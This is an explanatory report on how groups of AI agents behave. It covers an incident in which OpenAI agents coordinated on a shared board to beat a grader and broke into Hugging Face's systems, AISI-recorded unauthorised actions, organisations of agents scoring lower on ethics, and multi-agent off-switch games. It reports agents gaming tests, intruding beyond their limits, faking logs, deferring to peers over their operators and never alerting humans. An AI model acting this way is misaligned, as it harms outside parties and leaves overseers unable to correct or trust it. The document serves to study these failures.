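OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal server. Agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of others there, and on the evening of 8 July one of them left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6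 Sol.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would read their logs and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

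The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the grader. On 11 July one agent found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent, but had no time to check its work.

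| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' logs in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

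Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that proposed the email accepted the veto. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the logs found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised concerns on the message board.

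### Sacrifices and successors

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could see how the grader treated its own submission. Some agents therefore left behind small programs to report to the board while the grader was working. One program sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. Getting this information was a group ability, because no agent, however capable, could have learned it alone from its own submission.

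These reports could not help the agents that sent them, and a malfunction could spoil an agent's result. In other, riskier experiments, some agents agreed to disable the program they needed for their task so that others could see what happened. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent tried to postpone its experiment, another argued that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead.

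Many of these volunteers sacrificed little, because they had little budget left or believed that the imagined check would disqualify them anyway. One agent gave up a very large budget, but it reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed leaving reports behind judged the risk to its task too great and deleted its own program minutes before submitting.

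The evidence on persistence is also mixed. About ten hours after the board began, the founder handed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of agents and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. But it had the same impossible task as the founder, so it would probably have pursued the same goal without the notes.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity then fell sharply. This is some evidence that the group's aim did not persist without those agents, although activity may also have fallen because the attack had produced little that helped with the grader.

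The group's conventions lasted better. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and the practice spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and picked up the practice from the messages there.

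### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 logs, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the internal model, so they could not test how it would behave under other conditions. In about 7% of the logs, agents had faked some of the recorded actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they might have missed more convincing ones.

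Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the logs. Its accounts of altruism and teamwork, which are a large part of the evidence for a group aim, may therefore be too flattering.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. One gap they note concerns the training of the internal model. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

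### Messages left for later runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a looser kind of cooperation the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models with open internet access. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

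One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them. This doesn't require a group aim, because all the agents had the same challenge and a ready-made account saves effort for anyone working on it.

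In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, therefore contributed to both incidents. AISI adds that some agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly, and that it cannot yet tell when they understood that they were affecting the real world.

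### Why the agents worked together

If the group of OpenAI agents had an aim of its own, its members should have served that aim even when doing so did not help their scores. Some did, but many of their sacrifices were small, and the group never pursued anything far removed from what each stuck agent was already trying to do.

A simpler explanation is that each agent was trying to pass its own test and used the board to learn how. This fits the 97 agents that sought information about the grader. It also explains why agents with different tasks joined the same projects, since a way to get past the grader would help them all.

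It does not explain why the agents contributed so freely. Suppose an experiment uses up an agent's last 5% chance of passing but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group gains three passes and loses 0.05, but the agent that ran the experiment only loses. An agent that cared only about its own score would use what others posted on the board and leave the experiments to them. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free-riding.

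Training may explain the difference. Companies train models to work as subagents, which take assignments from a lead agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason agents deferred to others on the board. One agent that had promised to run a risky experiment reasoned, "We should obey collective." A model that has learned to treat any message containing a task as an instruction might join a stranger's project as readily as its operator's.

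Deference can't be the whole explanation either, because only 25 of the 100 agents joined after an assignment or as part of a division of labour, and nobody told the founder to start the board. Score-seeking and learned deference together probably explain most of what happened. The agents' wish to pass explains the group's goal, and a trained habit of helping other agents explains why they worked toward it to their own detriment.

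The record can be explained without a separate group aim, though the missing information about training leaves room for doubt. Researchers could test OpenAI's explanation by putting two versions of a model, one with subagent training and one without, on a board with requests for help on tasks that benefit no member. Agents that act only to raise their scores would ignore the requests. If OpenAI is right, the version with subagent training should help more.

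It is also unclear how much the group changed its members. Agents seem to have found the board mostly when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so Anderson thinks they may have been unusually open to bad influence. Comparing their behaviour before and after the first visit would help, but each agent's budget was also running down, which could change its behaviour too.

### Safe members in an unsafe organisation

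An organisation of agents can behave worse than its members even when its goal comes from an ordinary client. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model. Most of the team work at Anthropic.

Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its market share and profits, a goal Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which fake news drew more views, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

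The researchers scored the results for business value and ethics. For proposals, a model scored ethics by how well each one fitted the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

With Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics on average. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explains little of the difference. Leaving out refusals reduced the ethics gap in proposals only from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. Human raters, who did not know which system had written a proposal, gave organisations 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

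Judging from the logs, there seem to be two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When others raised concerns by email, these agents ignored them and later stopped writing to them. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a dubious project 30% of the time. The organisation would refuse 83% of the time if one refusal could stop the project, but only about once in 400 times if the rest could carry on without the objectors, because all five would have to refuse.

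The effect varies with the model. With Opus 4.5, the organisations' ethics penalty shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so an organisation had less room to score lower. Layout and size made little difference across 90 organisations. Better training can therefore remove much of the problem, but a developer would have to test the organisation itself to find out whether it had.

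### When waiting for approval stops paying

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows why a single agent might choose to be corrigible. The agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision. Suppose it gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6 because a person who knows the true value will block the action when it is harmful.

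The advantage of waiting disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove an exact condition for an agent whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ at 2 and β at 1, the agent waits if its estimate lies between −2 and 2. Above that range it acts without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off.

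A second agent can change this calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems that both detect a threat to undersea cables.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. It also waits if it expects B to wait. But if it expects B to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it acts. Both waiting and both acting are therefore Nash equilibria. When both act, neither system defers to people, although each would have if the other were off, and each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both waited.

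The group can avoid this outcome. If A thinks that B will wait with probability q and otherwise act, waiting is worth 2 + 4q and acting is worth 3 + q, so A should wait if q is at least one third. The two systems fail only if each is quite pessimistic about the other, and a reliable way to show each other that they are waiting would remove the problem.

Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that share the same payoffs. They prove that two individually corrigible agents are corrigible as a group if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail when the values combine in other ways, for instance when two repairs interfere with each other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already worked out what an agent must believe to keep asking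 a person for supervision while it faces an adversary.

These mathematical models contain no language models. They show that a group of individually corrigible agents is not guaranteed to be corrigible, but they describe the Hugging Face attack poorly, since hardly any agent in it considered asking a person.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, the members with the most ambitious goals will try hardest to spread them. And when developers shut groups down, the groups with the most persistent goals are most likely to survive.

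Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence, because the group stayed focused on its test. Its agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. He expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck will increasingly be the ambitious ones. But developers will also give better models harder tasks, so agents with modest goals will probably keep getting stuck too.

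The group's means did grow. Agents first asked for ideas about one task, then sought credentials and infrastructure that might be useful later, and 66 of the 100 in the sample gave this as a reason for attacking. A group can do serious damage this way even if its goal stays modest, so the danger doesn't depend on Anderson being right about ambition.

His argument about survival has the weakest support. He cites the fact that agents established another message board after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one. But the wipe on 6 July erased every message, and the agents that built the new board two days later apparently started from nothing. The same kind of model in the same situation produced the same behavior again, which is a correlated failure rather than the survival of a persistent group.

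Selection requires something that passes from one group to the next. The accounts and instructions that AISI found are a small example. Training could be a larger one, since some OpenAI models encountered these message boards during training, and descriptions of the attack will probably end up in later models' training data. Even then, the surviving groups might only be better at hiding, because even a group whose only goal is passing scores has a reason to avoid being shut down.

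## How well open-ended experiments predict deployment

Before the attack on Hugging Face, no sandbox study had staged a failure on that scale. But researchers had built towns, markets and social networks for agents, mostly as open-ended experiments. These experiments predict real use only to the extent that their results hold outside the test, a property called external validity.

If shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 90% of the time in a simulated market and 30% of the time on a real website, the simulation would have found a real tendency but overstated it threefold. Detecting this error requires both numbers, so Pierucci and colleagues end their method for studying groups of agents by comparing results with data from deployed systems. They note that a mismatch may mean the simulation left out something important, or that something else affected the field data. For most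 open-ended experiments with agents, nobody has measured the corresponding behavior in deployment.

### From a simulated town to real trades

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated small town, each with a short biography and a memory of what it had seen. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, 12 other agents heard about the party and five came. The agents surprisingly spread the invitations and turned up without a script, though a person had supplied the idea.

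*Project Sid* (2024), by the startup Altera, ran up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs and voted on changes to a tax rule. The researchers also made some agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and its ideas spread to other agents. Again, people had chosen the ideas that the agents spread.

A town whose residents mostly get along can't show what agents do when their owners want different things. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a population of agents is a society only if its members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. By this standard, the 25 townspeople were too few and their goals too cooperative. A later simulation with 10,000 agents reproduced political polarisation, but its agents also had cooperative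 goals, and its designers fixed the rules. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system has all four properties. Their standard excludes some useful tests, since two sellers are enough for tacit collusion, but it helps judge which failures a simulation could have revealed.

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. In the first month, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The public could watch the agents and, at first, talk to them, so the sum is weak evidence of how well agents would raise money from strangers.

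*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft in which buyers and sellers have different interests and each customer and business has an agent. The customers are invented, as are the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent isn't told which restaurants can meet a request or at what price, and a restaurant's agent isn't told the customer's budget. The agents can search, send messages, propose orders, pay and check for replies.

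The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results fell sharply as the market grew. The main surprise was that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a fast response over a better one at 10 to 30 times. If the first of two offers is ten times as likely to win as the second, it wins ten orders out of 11, so a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from improving its food. A platform could collect offers for a minute and show them together, though agents might then favour whichever was listed first.

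In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents listed over 500 items in a Slack channel, where a program chose agents at random to post, bid or close a deal.

The main surprise was that people with the weaker model did worse without noticing. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three if people had no preference.

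Another agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. This mistake may come from the short interview, since a shopping service that knew his past purchases would probably have avoided it. The weaker model's disadvantage is more likely to carry over to deployment, because it appeared in real negotiations over many different goods.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook is harder to interpret because it is a live platform, not a test, yet its agents have no real work to do there. It opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for agents, similar to Reddit. An owner who runs an agent on OpenClaw installs a file with instructions for the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server, every 30 minutes by default, and follow it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism and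 to be calling for the end of humanity, and news media around the world reported on them.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected posts and comments from the first eight months and found that only 184,909 agents had written anything, about 12% of those registered. Reporters also found that a security hole in the site let people post as any agent.

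Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that followed their schedules from agents that people were prompting. The method uses the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people, and the rest were unclear.

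These percentages are probably less informative than they look. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and decides each time whether to post, with probability p. Its CoV is √(1 − p), even if no person ever intervenes. An agent that posts one time in four has a CoV of 0.87 and falls into the unclear group. It counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three times in four. If its owner also switches the computer off at night, the agent's CoV may rise above 1. Human-written posts can also be misclassified as autonomous, because a person can write an advertisement and have the agent post it on schedule.

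Li relies on a 44-hour shutdown to support the method. When the site returned, owners had to set up new login details for every agent. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as expected if owners who were actively prompting their agents came back first. But the paper also attributes a high share of regularly timed agents over the first three days to agents that needed no setup and returned before people did. These explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown is weak support.

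There are better reasons to doubt the famous stories. Li traced six viral themes to their first posts and found none that began with a clearly autonomous agent. One of them, the phrase "my human", came from the platform's own instructions. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Four accounts, probably under one person's control, wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the data, nearly all on one day. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, acknowledges that it cannot verify which posts came from autonomous agents. A model may have written the Crustafarian texts, since models can easily write scripture on request, but the episode is not evidence that agents invent religions unprompted.

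### Whether the agents influenced one another

If agents on Moltbook learned from one another, their posts should change after feedback or conversation. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) split each agent's history into blocks of posts (ten, for example) and checked whether each block moved closer in meaning to the agent's most upvoted posts from the previous block. The movement was no larger than when they shuffled the votes at random. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

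In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found similar detachment in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments made over 40 days. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated 3.3% of the time, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more influence, with agents posting more after their most upvoted post. They checked whether more than half of an agent's posts came after that one. But if early posts drew the most votes because the site was busiest then, most agents would pass this check without reacting to votes.

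They also found that agents objected to spam. On 9 February, 96% of all posts were commands for trading a token, and agents in communities devoted to other subjects complained. The researchers counted 305 complaints, about one for every 2,000 token posts that month. Some agents evidently noticed what others were doing, though a person could have told an agent to complain as easily as to write a manifesto.

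Feng and colleagues also report that hostile comments early in a thread made later ones more likely. An agent has usually read the thread it is replying to, so some influence is almost guaranteed, and a provocative topic could also have caused both the early and the later hostility. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) gives the same caution about its own data, where replies show that agents talked to each other but not that one changed the other.

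A resemblance to human networks is not conclusive evidence either. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts on Moltbook attracted most of the comments and that interest in a post faded much as it does on Twitter. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* points out that such patterns can come from general properties of networks.

The evidence therefore favours weak influence on what agents write about, but leaves open whether they pick up something more specific. An agent could copy a harmful command from a post and keep writing about the same subjects, and the comparison by Li and colleagues would miss it. Testing this would require a copy of the site in which researchers control what each agent sees. Pierucci and colleagues built a small news feed modelled on Moltbook for this purpose, and varied the number of likes and the order of the items separately to see which makes agents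 follow the crowd.

The platform's instructions clearly influenced the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the instruction files from archived copies. Limits on posting changed behaviour at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Daily posts fell by half after the checklist was redesigned in March. Since many agents fetch the same file, a mistake or an attack in it could reach most of them within an hour or so, which would be a correlated failure.

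Moltbook thus provides one of the few comparisons between a simulation and a live platform, and the simulation was a poor predictor of how agents behaved on the platform. Agents in Park's town formed relationships and remembered them, while agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulation's goals and social context, which Moltbook's agents lack. The behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face supports this explanation, because they all needed help with their tests and answered one another within hours. Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to how agents behave when they depend on each other's work.

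### Tests that exaggerate failures

Agents that run on the same model tend to act alike, so tests with single-model populations probably overstate correlated failures. They may also overstate how easily sellers settle on the same high price. But these tests miss failures that come from differences between models, such as the weaker agents' losses in Project Deal, where Opus sellers received $18.63 on average from Opus buyers and $24.18 from Haiku buyers.

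Researchers can fix this by mixing models, but they can't test every mixture. In a group of three agents, four models allow 20 combinations and ten models allow 220. Researchers could instead pick each agent's model at random, weighted by how often people use each model.

Most tests also leave out reputation and law. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A simulated seller that breaks a promise usually loses nothing beyond the next few sales, while a real firm could lose its licence. Tests therefore tend to show more cheating than a regulated market would. The exaggeration is smaller for new kinds of trade, because Anthropic notes that there are no legal rules yet for models that make deals on people's behalf.

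Researchers could add reviews, refunds or a court one at a time and measure how much each helps. Bansal and colleagues designed their market so that others can add reviews and refunds without rebuilding the agents. But agents also have to use these mechanisms. Moltbook has voting, yet only 1,084 of its 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and harmful posts stayed up.

The traders in Project Deal were coworkers, and one participant told Claude to be nice for that reason. Concern for their reputations outside the market probably made this group kinder than strangers would be, so the experiment may have missed some hard bargaining and deceit.

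### Tests that hide failures

Short runs can miss rare failures. Suppose a group of agents has a 1% chance each day of starting a serious conflict. The chance of seeing at least one conflict among 20 such groups would be only 18% in a one-day test, but more than 99% over 30 days. Tests of small groups can also miss failures, since some appear only in larger groups, as the falling performance in Microsoft's market suggests.

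Short runs can also make a passing phase look like a lasting pattern. On Moltbook, the four busiest accounts' share of comments fell from 32% to 0.5% within days. Of the agents that Li first classified as autonomous, 75% had stopped posting by the later part of the two-week study. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000, then fell by more than 90%.

Longer runs are the obvious remedy, but they cost more, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Researchers can save time by starting some groups with a long history already in memory, as in the naming-game test of whether a minority could overturn a convention. They would still need a few long runs to check that the invented history has the same effect as a real one.

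Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. Some may behave well only because they suspect someone is watching, as Opus 4.8 may have done in the vending tests. But an agent that thinks it is playing a game may also behave worse than it would with real customers. Thinking it was a game would not explain Fable 5's price-fixing, because the model had said that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation.

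Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by using real tasks and leaving out scores and round numbers. They can also ask the model after each run whether it thought the situation was real, then compare the runs where it said yes with those where it said no. The model's answer may be wrong, and researchers can't remove every clue that it is being tested. Even in Project Deal, which involved real goods, one agent claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person on the internet.

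### Tests that can mislead either way

The effect of an agent's prompt varies between experiments. A single reminder about undercutting lowered the prices of GPT-4 sellers, but in Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that prompts in general matter a lot or a little.

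A researcher who writes one prompt and tests it many times learns only how reliable the result is for that prompt. It would be better to collect instructions from people who would use such agents, as Project Deal did, and report how much the outcome varies between instructions, because an average can hide the few prompts that cause most of the harm.

Knowledge of textbook games can also shift a model's behaviour in either direction. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may defect because books on game theory recommend it, or cooperate because popular accounts praise cooperation. Most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned recognised the naming game as a coordination game, so tests of that kind may exaggerate how easily agents agree on unfamiliar matters.

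Researchers can check whether an agent is repeating the usual answer to a familiar story by keeping the story and changing the payoffs. In the example of two agents that share a server, suppose any agent that floods the server now loses 3 points. Against an agent that holds back, flooding now earns 2 and holding back earns 3. Against an agent that floods, flooding earns −2 and holding back earns 0. Holding back is better in both cases, so an agent that still floods is probably repeating the usual answer. Researchers can also hide the game inside an ordinary job, as Anthropic did when it gave three agents conflicting programming tasks.

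Tests on older models can overstate some failures and miss others. Agents on older models lost more work to conflicting code changes than agents on newer models, so a test from early 2026 may exaggerate failures caused by a lack of skill. The same test would miss failures that require skill, because an agent that can't break into a company's servers won't do so, however many others encourage it. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.5 with Haiku 4.5 is also dated, though a gap between strong and weak agents may well persist as both improve.

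The best remedy is to rerun the same test on each new model, which anyone can do because Microsoft has published the code for its marketplace. If the preference for the first offer shrinks with each release, the old figure of 10 to 30 times will soon be outdated. If it stays the same over several releases from different companies, a platform should expect it in real customers' agents and design its market accordingly.
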